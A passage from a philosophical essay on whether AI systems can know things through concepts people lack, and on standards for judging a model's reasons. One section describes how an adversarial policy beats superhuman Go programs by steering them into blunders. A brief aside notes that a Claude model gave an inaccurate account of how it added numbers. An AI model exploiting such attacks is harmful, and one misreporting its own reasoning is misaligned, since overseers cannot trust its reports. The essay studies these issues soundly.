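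Machines can also improve human play without supplying new concepts. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, an analysis of 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players over four decades, found two periods of substantial improvement. The first came with personal computers and the internet in the late 1990s, and the second coincided with neural networks for chess in the late 2010s. Players in the first period had no neural networks like AlphaZero to learn from, so easier access to games and to programs that find mistakes may have been enough to improve their play.

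### Superhuman programs that lose to bad play

The studies of human improvement all rely on a strong program to judge which moves are good. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this judgement can fail badly. They trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

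The opponent does not play Go well, but it wins by leading KataGo into serious blunders that a much weaker player would avoid. A score of 97% normally corresponds to an Elo advantage of about 600 points, so a rating based on these games would wrongly place the opponent that far above KataGo. An Elo rating reduces strength to a single number, but the attack works because KataGo can be far stronger than people in nearly all games and far weaker in a few kinds of position.

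Human experts have learned the method and consistently beaten superhuman programs without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, has won this way himself. The moves are visible and legal, unlike the pattern that makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Because the rules of Go determine who won, KataGo's mistakes are not just mistakes by a human standard. In these positions, people have knowledge that the program lacks, and this knowledge belongs in H − M.

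Part of the explanation is probably that such programs learn mainly from games against themselves. Those games contain many positions that arise from good play but few that arise from the attacker's odd moves, so a feature that predicts the winner almost perfectly in the first kind of position may be wrong in the second. A lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the central weakness remained when Wang and colleagues tested versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

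The same attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without further adjustment. Agreement among these programs about a position is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, as is agreement among votes from language models that share errors. The experiments did not include AlphaZero's chess, so they do not show that its queen retreat is a mistake.

A program's superhuman strength shows that the features behind its moves work in the positions that strong play tends to produce. AlphaGo's move 37 arose from strong play, so the program's record was good evidence that the move deserved study. That record is much weaker evidence about a position that an opponent has deliberately set up, where an amateur who counts out the moves may have a better reason for a move than the program does.

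## Whether a model can know something through concepts people lack

AlphaZero chose the queen retreat to c1 before any grandmaster had studied the idea behind it. If the retreat really was the only plan that kept White's advantage, did AlphaZero know that? The question is easier to answer for a simpler machine. Suppose a network classifies tissue slides as "tumour" or "no tumour" using a single feature, F, that no pathologist can see or name. F has remained correlated with tumours in every hospital that has tried the network. The network now correctly labels a new slide "tumour".

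One answer is that the network knows what people take its output to mean, that the slide shows a tumour. Another is that it knows only that the slide has F. A sceptic would say that it knows nothing. Choosing between these answers requires an account of both knowledge and what a proposition is.

### What the output expresses

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's output, a string of symbols, from the proposition about the world that the string may or may not correspond to. The tissue network's output is only activity in one of two final units, and people have labelled that unit "tumour".

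Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. Robert Stalnaker takes a proposition to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. If the network's state and a pathologist's belief are true in exactly the same worlds, they have the same content, however each came about. On this view, people can have beliefs without understanding the terms a theorist uses to describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) notes that few people outside philosophy know anything about the theory of possible worlds.

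Treating propositions as sets of possible worlds is too coarse for arithmetic. "36 + 59 = 95" and "2 + 2 = 4" are both true in every possible world, so they count as the same proposition. This makes it far too easy to conclude that a network that adds by using angles knows what a child who carries the 1 knows. On Bertrand Russell's view, propositions are made up of the objects and properties they are about, so the two sums are different propositions. A network using an unfamiliar method can still arrive at the same proposition as a child using the school method, since the numbers are the same however one thinks of them.

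Followers of Gottlob Frege hold that propositions are made up of concepts, or ways of thinking about things. Someone can therefore believe that the morning star is bright and doubt that the evening star is, though both are Venus. This view leads to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conceptual constraint, that a report of what someone thinks should use only concepts the thinker has. If a driver believes that her car is in the driveway, describing her belief in terms of particle physics would misreport it, even if the description fitted the same car and driveway. Likewise, if the network has no concept of a tumour, "it knows that the slide shows a tumour" is a misreport. If it has a different concept that people lack, no sentence people now have would correctly report what the network represents.

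Even on the first two views, one has to decide whether the network's state is about tumours or about F. The two properties differ, since F could occur without a tumour at a hospital where nobody has tested the network. There is a good case that the final output is about tumours, because training adjusted it to match pathologists' labels and people use it as a sign of tumours. The activity further inside the network is more plausibly about F. The network may then use F to reach its answer without the answer being about F. Similarly, people can learn that a friend has arrived by recognising facial proportions they could not name.

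### Representing without concepts

In 1982 Gareth Evans introduced the term *nonconceptual content* to describe states like the perception of those proportions. A state has nonconceptual content if it represents the world in a way that its bearer lacks the concepts to specify. Evans held that the information from perception is nonconceptual and becomes conscious only when it feeds into a system that applies concepts and reasons. Christopher Peacocke argued that perception is more fine-grained than thought, because people see many more shades of colour than they have concepts for. John McDowell replied that anyone looking at a shade can think of it as "that shade". Critics of this reply object that people often fail to recognise the same shade again, so they hardly have a concept of it.

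If the tissue network's states can have nonconceptual content, the network could represent F without having a concept of it. In the usual examples of nonconceptual content, the philosopher describing the perceiver's state has the concepts the perceiver lacks, but nobody has a concept of F. Researchers could still specify F by writing down the function of pixel values that computes it, even if they could never recognise F by looking.

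Richard Heck pointed out in 2000 that the theory conflates two claims. The stronger is that perceptions have a different type of content from beliefs. The weaker is only that a perceiver can be in a perceptual state without the concepts that a belief with the same content would require. If only the weaker claim is true, the network's state could have exactly the same content as the pathologist's belief. José Luis Bermúdez doubts that the weaker claim can be held without the stronger one, because on its own it doesn't explain why beliefs need concepts and perceptions do not. If he is right, "the slide shows a tumour" is at best a translation of what the network represents.

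The network may also have no concepts at all. Evans holds that concepts can be recombined, so someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is kind can also think that Bob is tall. A network that only sorts slides doesn't recombine concepts in this way. *Nonconceptual Content and the Nature of Perceptual Experience* uses "Autonomy Principle" for the claim that a creature without any concepts can have states with nonconceptual content. Peacocke first rejected the claim and later accepted it. But even if it is true, it would show only that such a network could represent things, not that it could know them. Early stages of visual processing in the brain may represent edges, but nobody concludes that they know anything.

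### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

A model more capable than the tissue network might have a whole system of concepts unlike ours. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that this idea makes no sense. He identified a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A scheme different from ours would then have to be "largely true but not translatable". According to the logician Alfred Tarski, a theory of truth for a language must imply, for every sentence s of that language, a statement of the form

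s is true if and only if p

where p translates s into the language of the theory. Davidson concluded that we do not understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation. We therefore have no way to make sense of a language that is mostly true and wholly untranslatable.

In his view, partial failures of translation do not show that someone has different concepts either. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, the friend either has mistaken the boat or uses the word "yawl" differently. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they are right about most things, and no evidence can force us to attribute a remaining difference to their concepts rather than their beliefs. So we could never have grounds to judge that someone's concepts were radically different from ours.

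This argument counts less against non-human features than it seems to. Davidson accepts that one language may have predicates that match nothing in another, as long as both languages refer to the same objects. Pathologists and the network sort the same slides, and both can be checked against the same biopsies, so people's lack of a concept matching F is the kind of local gap he finds intelligible. People can also test the network's answers without translating F, because the answers are in terms they use.

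Davidson's conclusion about whole schemes is also disputed. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that he equivocates when he moves from the absence of untranslatable languages to the absence of alternative schemes. Thomas Nagel imagined people who never developed beyond the mental age of nine. They could not translate general relativity into anything they understood, but a philosopher among them would be wrong to use Davidson's argument to deny that there was anything to understand. Adults may be in the same position relative to other minds. This reply is persuasive, but it establishes only that such concepts are possible, not how to recognise them in a network.

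Davidson's argument is a stronger objection to the idea that an uninterpretable model has beliefs. He doubts that we can attribute complex beliefs to a speaker whose words we cannot translate. If nobody could interpret anything a model did, the sceptic would have a strong case that it knows nothing.

### Four theories of knowledge

Most theories of knowledge have no condition on how familiar a method is. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, counts a belief as justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman added that the believer must not have had another reliable process available that would have led them to drop the belief. Safety theories require that the belief could not easily have been false, given how the believer formed it. Ernest Sosa's virtue epistemology compares a belief to an archer's shot and requires that the belief be true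 because of the believer's competence, not luck. Sosa calls this animal knowledge, and calls it reflective knowledge only when the believer also has a view of why their competence is reliable.

Wilfrid Sellars held that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say. In his view, to know by looking that a tie is green, a person must report its colour reliably and also know that such reports are reliable. McDowell also places knowledge in this space, but he thinks a person's reason for believing something can be the fact that they see that it is so.

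Three well-known cases help to test these theories:

- A chick sexer separates male from female chicks a day after hatching. In the philosophers' version, sexers are very accurate but cannot explain how they do it.
- Laurence BonJour's Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power. He finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and it is true.
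- A woman with four types of colour receptor sees which fruit is ripe by a difference in colour that is invisible to most people.

| Case | Reliabilism | Safety | Sosa's theory | Space of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chick sexer | Knows | Knows | Animal knowledge; reflective if aware of why the skill is reliable | Knows, if aware of a good record |
| Norman | Knows on the simple version; not with Goldman's added condition | Knows | Animal knowledge only | Does not know |
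| Woman with four receptor types | Knows | Knows | Animal knowledge, and reflective if she understands her ability | Knows |
| Tissue network | Knows, if it has beliefs | Knows, if it has beliefs and conditions resemble those tested | Animal knowledge, if it has beliefs | Does not know |

BonJour meant Norman as a counterexample to reliabilism, because from Norman's point of view the belief is a hunch. Goldman's added condition can handle the case, since Norman could have reflected that he had no reason to trust such hunches. The woman's ability is equally unusual, but she has grounds for trusting her eyes, and anyone who doubts her can cut the fruit open. If Norman checked a hundred of his hunches against the newspapers, he would have grounds too. The objection is therefore that Norman lacks grounds for his belief, and it does not depend on other people lacking his power.

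On the space-of-reasons view, the network lacks knowledge because it cannot consider or offer reasons, and it would still lack knowledge if it recognised tumours exactly as pathologists do. On the other theories, whether the network knows anything depends on whether it has beliefs. A thermometer is reliable, and its reading could not easily have been wrong, but it knows nothing because it has no beliefs.

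An image that fools the network may differ from the real slide by two brightness steps per pixel, but this makes the network's answer unsafe only if that image could easily have turned up. The same fragility therefore matters little in a laboratory that nobody attacks, but would make many of an abuse filter's correct answers unsafe. A network with 99% accuracy can still give an unsafe answer on a borderline slide if a slightly different stain would have changed the answer.

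Whether or not the network itself knows that a slide shows a tumour, a pathologist who knows its track record may learn this from it, as one learns the temperature from a thermometer. On Vandenburgh's stricter account, it also matters whether the network used the right features. None of the four theories requires people to have concepts for those features, and F could be a dependable sign of a tumour even if it were an artefact of the network's processing.

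### Whether language models believe anything

Because knowledge depends so much on belief, language models are better candidates for knowledge than the tissue network. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) adapts philosophers' definitions of knowledge to language models. A model counts as believing a proposition, such as that Berlin is the capital of Germany, if its confidence in that proposition is high compared with its confidence in the alternatives, such as other cities being the capital. The least demanding definition comes from Crispin Sartwell, who held that knowledge is just true belief. But Sartwell also held that nobody can have one belief in isolation, so someone with no related beliefs about numbers cannot believe Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

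The tissue network fails this test however confident it is, because it has no states about cells, patients or disease that "tumour" could be related to. A language model can also answer questions about all three. So even the definition that places no condition on how a belief is reached rules out some reliable systems.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that language models have beliefs or know things as people do. It proposes to judge their outputs anyway, because users treat them as claims to knowledge. If a model without access to tracking data outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday", the assertion is unjustified even if the package arrives that day. A model should therefore express only as much confidence as its evidence supports. This standard is more useful to someone waiting for a package, but it sets aside whether the model knows anything. It is also hard to apply when the evidence is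 a feature like F, because people must first find out how much confidence that feature supports.

### New words for a model's concepts

If people could acquire a model's concepts, they could report its content in its own terms and examine its reasons themselves. In *Beyond interpretability*, a 2022 keynote at the ICLR conference, the computer scientist Been Kim proposed that researchers aim for a language that lets people learn from AI. She said the language would be imperfect but useful. In a later talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, she argued that people have to expand what they know because machine and human concepts do not coincide.

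Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that models have and people lack. They argue that calling a unit in a network a "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment, while a new word reminds them that it may not. They add that a useful word must be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. They prefer new words to long descriptions in ordinary English because people would struggle to talk about houses if they had to describe one every time, and could not form words like "houseboat".

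Their method adds one new word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers train only the new word's list. They use pairs of responses, one that fits the intended meaning and one that does not. To find out what Gemma, a Google model, treats as a good answer, they had it score its own responses and trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They then used the word to ask for new answers. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones. The good answers used effusive language, and the one bad answer they print is a refusal. The experiment shows that the method can carry information from a model to people, but not that it can convey a concept they lack, because people can describe both kinds of answer in existing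 words.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models what such words mean. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers, and then had Gemma describe each word in English. They tested each description by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. On average, the trained words moved Gemma's behaviour 92% of the way from its default to the training examples, and the longer descriptions moved it 83% of the way. Some descriptions worked much less well. For a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, the description moved its behaviour only 32% of the way, compared with 103% for the word itself.

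A model can use a word in a way that people don't, even when people understand the concept it stands for. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini, another Google model, the median fell from 37 to 4. No English speaker would guess this use of "lack", which the researchers call a "machine-only synonym", but everyone understands brevity. The researchers also chose all seven concepts themselves. A test for concepts that only machines have would start with one that nobody can name, as the grandmaster study tried to do.

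### What a model can put into words

Asking a model to describe its concepts also assumes that the relevant states are available for description. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal states that Anthropic's Claude models can report. They measured how a small change in the activity h at one layer affects the activity at the last layer, and averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

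J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The last layer's activity determines which word comes next, so J shows which words a pattern of activity tends to make the model output, now or later. This tool is called the Jacobian lens.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar replacements in 50 two-step questions changed the answer to fit the new pattern 70% of the time.

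The states the lens can read accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Much of the rest also affects behaviour. When the model continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the patterns for numbers did not affect the breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared. The model answered 46, and replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to 65.

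The character count resembles Evans's account of perception, in which information can guide behaviour before it reaches a system that reasons and reports. It also bears on Sellars's requirement, since a model cannot cite a state as a reason if it cannot report that state. Reporting a state is not enough to justify a claim, though, and a report can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was when it explained how it added 36 and 59.

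Gurnee and colleagues found that much of the other 90%, which the lens does not reach, concerns grammar and bookkeeping, so it should not be treated as a store of alien concepts. People have a concept of a character count, for example, even when the model does not report it. The lens also can identify only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, and that vocabulary comes from texts people wrote. A concept with no human name might appear as several loosely related words or not at all. Some readings made no sense to the researchers, who could not tell whether these were noise, concepts without a one-word name, or content they had failed to recognise.

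### Concepts people could not acquire

People may lack a concept only because nobody has taught it to them yet. The grandmasters apparently picked up some of AlphaZero's ideas from a few dozen puzzles. Similarly, someone may be able to put a skill into words even when experts at it cannot. Chick sexing, for example, is less mysterious than philosophers make it sound. In 1987 Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar reported that, after brief instructions about which shapes to look for, novices sorted photographs of chicks about as well as experts did.

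Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who distinguished what learners can do alone from what they can do with help. A new word is most useful for a concept that people can learn with such help. Some concepts may always be beyond reach, even with help, but "beyond reach" can mean several things. Someone with three types of colour receptor will never see the shade by which the woman with four recognises ripe fruit, but with an instrument that measures wavelengths, they could identify the shade, name it and use it to choose fruit. On Russell's view, they would then think about the same property as she does, while on Frege's they would think about it through a different concept.

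Complexity is another barrier. Suppose F is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values, which is far simpler than most features in a deep network. Someone who did one multiplication a second would need about 28 hours to check one slide for F. A computer could do the sum for them, and they could learn where F occurs and what goes with it, but they might never see two slides with F as alike. Nagel's nine-year-olds face a harder limit, since no instrument would enable them to understand relativity.

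No experiment described so far has identified a concept of that last kind in a model. A failed attempt to teach people a concept would be weak evidence that they can't learn it, because the examples or the teacher might be at fault. Such a concept would not change the verdicts on the tissue network, which depend on its reliability, its beliefs and its ability to give reasons. But it would leave the network's users worse off. They could still know that a slide shows a tumour, because the network is usually right, but they could never check the grounds for that answer without relying on another machine.

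## What a standard for good reasons needs if it does not refer to people

Pathologists who rely on the unseen feature F need a way to judge it without seeing it. The failures described so far suggest that anyone who calls a feature a good reason should state what it predicts and under which conditions. They should also have evidence from outside the source of the training data, an account of where the feature comes from, and some sign of when it is likely to fail.

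If y is the target and E is the range, a set of environments, the claim about a feature f is roughly

accuracyₑ(f, y) ≥ r for every e in E

where r is the success rate that the use requires. Whether people can perceive f makes no difference to whether this is true.

### A stated target

The same feature can be a good reason for one conclusion and a poor one for another. Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, discusses a network that Wang and Kosinski trained on dating-site photographs of white Americans. Given five photographs of each person in a pair, one gay and one straight, it correctly identified which was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the network relied partly on grooming and on the conventions of profile pictures. These may be good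 evidence of how someone describes themselves on a dating site, but they are not evidence about hormones.

People choose the target, so the standard does refer to them in that respect, but choosing a question does not determine its answer. A more practical difficulty is that training data often record only a stand-in for the target. Sullivan describes Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from medical records, which did badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for the condition in routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to run tests. A stated target therefore has to include what someone actually measured.

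### A stated range

A claim that a feature is "robust" is incomplete unless it says what the feature is robust against. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) adopts a definition by Freiesleben and Grote that specifies both what should stay stable, such as accuracy, and what changes, such as the hospitals that supply the data. Buckner gives an example of a change that is easy to overlook. A face-recognition system identified a woman as a male colleague 88% of the time when she wore glasses with a printed pattern. A guarantee against faint changes to every pixel would not have covered the glasses, because they are plainly visible.

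The range has to cover the conditions in which people will use the model, and they should set it before they see the test results. Otherwise, they could justify any feature by narrowing the range. For example, the source tag is an excellent reason for answering "horse" if the range is the PASCAL collection of 2007, but that is no use to someone who wants to sort other photographs.

How often a process must be right to count as reliable also depends on the moral stakes of its use, as Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. If missing a melanoma is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor should order the biopsy whenever the chance of melanoma is above 5%. If an unnecessary operation is 19 times as bad as a missed one, the doctor should operate only if the chance of disease is above 95%. The same evidence can therefore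 be enough for a biopsy but not for an operation.

### Evidence from outside the training source

Sullivan uses the term *link uncertainty* for a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent. Her first example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and does not involve a neural network. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin with fewer than 30% of its own kind among its neighbours. The coins ended up in separate blocks, which showed that mild preferences could in principle produce a segregated city. In Sullivan's view, the model did not explain any actual city until years later, when researchers found evidence, still limited, that people do move for such reasons. Knowing whether a person or a computer had moved the coins would not have provided that evidence.

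She then compares equally opaque networks. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy, and its developers claim that it outperforms dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The link holds only for part of the population, because most of the training photographs showed white skin. The claim about hormones drawn from the dating-site network has almost no such support, and some evidence counts against it.

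This seems to favour features that scientists have already studied, which are mostly features that people noticed, but the advantage is not permanent. The retinal differences between men and women also lacked support from earlier research until a network led researchers to them. Researchers could find support for a fragile pattern in the same way. For now, the evidence for it has to come from tests of that pattern, whereas decades of medical research can support a feature of moles.

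Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, disputes the diagnosis. She argues that machine-learning models, unlike Schelling's coins, are already grounded in data about their subject, and that people lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the correlations. This fairly describes the dating-site network, which found real correlations that its developers explained badly. For prediction, though, lacking that knowledge matters less than lacking tests, because a hospital can find out whether a network works on its own slides without knowing why it works.

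### An account of origin, or a good record

Nobody can test every condition in a wide range, but knowing where a feature comes from helps people decide which ones to test. Once researchers knew that technicians placed the metal token in the chest X-rays, they had an obvious reason to worry about hospitals with different technicians.

The main objection is that people trust many processes they cannot follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, start from computer simulations, which take far too many steps for anyone to check. Their *computational reliabilism* adapts Goldman's theory to say that a belief produced by a reliable simulation is justified, even if nobody can check the computation. Goldman had compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine, which makes the next good cup more likely even if its owner does not know how it works.

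Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for thinking the process reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons. Researchers can check that a program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can also check whether differently built models agree, look at the record of past successes and failures, and consult experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion rather weak evidence on its own. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán, 2023) extends the view to machine learning, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) defends it as an alternative to demanding that algorithms be transparent.

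A record of success can be strong evidence. If a network classifies 300 randomly chosen slides from a hospital without a mistake, its error rate is unlikely to be above 1%, because a network with a higher rate would get all 300 right less than 5% of the time. But that conclusion applies only to slides made under the same conditions.

Critics have found other gaps. Each source of reliability needs support of its own, and Durán and Formanek say they cannot answer where this chain of support ends. Schmidt and Blatt add that reliability depends on the person as well as the machine. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a developer may treat it as a good guess while a new user takes it as certain, so the same output leads to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in the other. They also note that adversarial attacks weaken the four sources, because an attacker can create conditions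 that no past record includes.

The need for an account of origin is therefore a matter of degree. A laboratory that uses a network only on its own slides, and retests it whenever the dye changes, could do without one. A company that sells the network to hospitals it has never visited needs one much more.

Such an account does not have to be easy to understand. *Dissecting explanatory power* (Ylikoski and Kuorikoski, 2010) distinguishes five ways in which an explanation can be good. It can hold up when background conditions change, describe precisely what it explains, be factually accurate, fit with other theories, and be easy for people to understand. These qualities are partly independent and often conflict. For example, adding a network's exact weights to an explanation of its answer makes the explanation more precise but much harder to read. *Explanatory Power* (Saatsi, 2022) similarly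 separates how an explanation relates to the world from how it relates to the people who use it.

The other four may still depend on people, because Ylikoski and Kuorikoski regard understanding as an ability to draw inferences, and somebody has to have that ability. But that person need not be able to recognise the feature. Researchers who can calculate how F will respond to a new dye have a useful explanation of F even if every slide still looks the same to them.

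### A sign of failure

A high success rate gives little indication of which answers to doubt. Durán defends reliabilism against an objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who worries about serious errors that are too rare to affect the statistics, such as when software that almost always identifies the right suspect picks out an innocent person. One such error doesn't show that the software is unreliable on average, but it does show why average reliability is not enough for the person accused.

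Suppose a network is right on 950 of 1,000 slides, and a warning system flags 100 of them, including 40 of the 50 errors. Pathologists can examine those 100 themselves. The other 900 include only 10 errors, so the network's accuracy where people rely on it rises from 95% to 98.9%.

Sometimes the method itself provides the warning. In the small language model that adds three numbers, a carry estimate close to a whole number marks a digit that may be wrong. For images, heatmaps might provide a warning. Mouton and colleagues show a kidney scan before and after a small attack. The heatmap of an adversarially trained network stayed on the relevant anatomy, while an ordinary network's changed markedly. This is a single example, and it does not test whether heatmap changes work as a warning.

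The objection to this requirement is that a warning system is also a classifier, and is reliable only on some inputs. If nobody has tested it on slides from a new scanner, the lack of a warning on those slides is little evidence that the predictions are right. Human experts also make mistakes without warning. Rejecting every feature that lacks a warning system would be unreasonable, but where errors could do serious harm, the lack of one is a reason to have someone check the answers.

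### Proofs that a computer can check

Most of these difficulties vanish in mathematics when a proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

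For a result with a Lean proof, the target is the formal statement and the range is every case it covers. The checker does not depend on the model that wrote the proof, and it rejects a proof with a missing step. The proof therefore supports the result even if the model found it through concepts that no mathematician has.

Without Lean, readers have to find the errors. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew a manuscript undermined by a sign error and two others that built on it, and revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable.

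Even when a proof has been checked, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, and the checked proof may differ from the argument they are reading. In September OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the two do not correspond. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. Anyone who studies the paper to learn why the checked result is true may therefore be studying a different argument, much as someone who believed Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 would have been wrong about the method it used.

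Some mathematicians also want more than correctness. A group that OpenAI consulted maintains that machine-made arguments do not remove the need for human understanding, according to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026).

### Legibility as a practical demand

In medicine and law, people need to understand a reason so that they can contest it. Suppose two networks detect tumours equally well in every test, one from the shape of cell nuclei and the other from F. If the first is wrong about a slide, a pathologist can point out that the nuclei look odd because the slide dried badly. If the second is wrong, she can only say that she disagrees. A hospital should prefer the first network, although the tests support both features equally. The same goes for a court hearing an appeal or an overseer deciding whether to shut a system down.

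Some challenges to a decision don't require a legible feature. If a bank recorded a loan applicant's income wrongly, the applicant needs to know only that income mattered and what figure the bank used to contest the error. But to argue that the bank's rule is unfair, the applicant needs to know the rule.

Alex London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still do not fully know how lithium steadies mood. Evidence that the drugs worked justified prescribing them. The comparison is good, but it supports opaque models only when there is similar evidence that they work for the patients in question.

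Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model cannot be completely faithful to it, because a completely faithful explanation could replace the model. She also argues that opaque models are often no more accurate than interpretable ones when the data consist of meaningful features. American courts have used COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will offend again. Rudin describes a rule of a few lines, using only age, sex and past offences, that predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS. She would not accept an opaque score as a good reason that is merely hard to read when someone's freedom depends on it and nobody can see whether it rests on a typing error or on something irrelevant to that person.

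Rudin's argument is hard to resist where a legible model does equally well. But it concerns what a court may rely on, which can differ from what the evidence supports. A tool that displayed F would let a patient contest a diagnosis without making F a better sign of tumours. Legible reasons can also be bad ones. Rudin's short rule predicts an arrest for any defendant who is male and aged 18 to 20, and a defendant can object to it because it is clear.

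Schmidt and Blatt doubt that a good track record can replace an explanation in every sensitive use, but they accept it where a full explanation would be too demanding and the benefits are large. They expect most users to depend on independent certification, since few could assess a system themselves. Doctors' preferences are an open question, and Mouton and colleagues suggest asking clinicians whether they prefer a more accurate network or one that is easier to interpret and performs better when conditions change.

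### Six cases

| Feature | Target and range | Evidence from outside the source | Origin | Sign of failure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source tag | A horse is in the picture; photographs from anywhere | Fails on a Ferrari with a tag | Known: who uploaded the picture | Visible once people know to look | Bad, except within that collection |
| Fragile feature in tissue slides | Type of tissue; slides from any hospital | Little better than chance on corrupted slides; other hospitals untested | Unknown | None known | Useful on similar slides, unproven at other hospitals, bad under attack |
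| Grass behind a cow | Kind of animal; any place | Fails for cows on beaches | Known: where cows usually live | An unusual setting | Bad, except where cows stand on grass and other animals don't |
| Addition by angles | Sum modulo 113; every pair of numbers | Proof for the formula, experiments on the network | Known: traced inside the network | A small gap between the top scores | Good |
| AlphaZero's queen retreat | Best move; positions of that kind | Mostly AlphaZero's own analysis | Partly known: games against itself | None known | Probably good, but needs an independent check |
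| KataGo's judgement of a position | Who will win; any legal play | Loses to the attacking program and to people who copy it | Partly known: games against itself | Known patterns of attack | Bad, except in ordinary strong play |

The verdicts on the source tag, the fragile feature, the grass and KataGo's judgement depend on the stated conditions. The verdict on addition by angles stays the same under any conditions, because the method works for every pair of numbers. The queen retreat remains in doubt even though the range of conditions is clear enough, because there is no way to assess the move independently of AlphaZero.

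People choose the targets and ranges in the table, and they can choose badly. A company that tests its network in one laboratory and sells it to fifty laboratories has chosen too small a range. Recognizing this mistake does not require comparing the network's features with those a pathologist uses.
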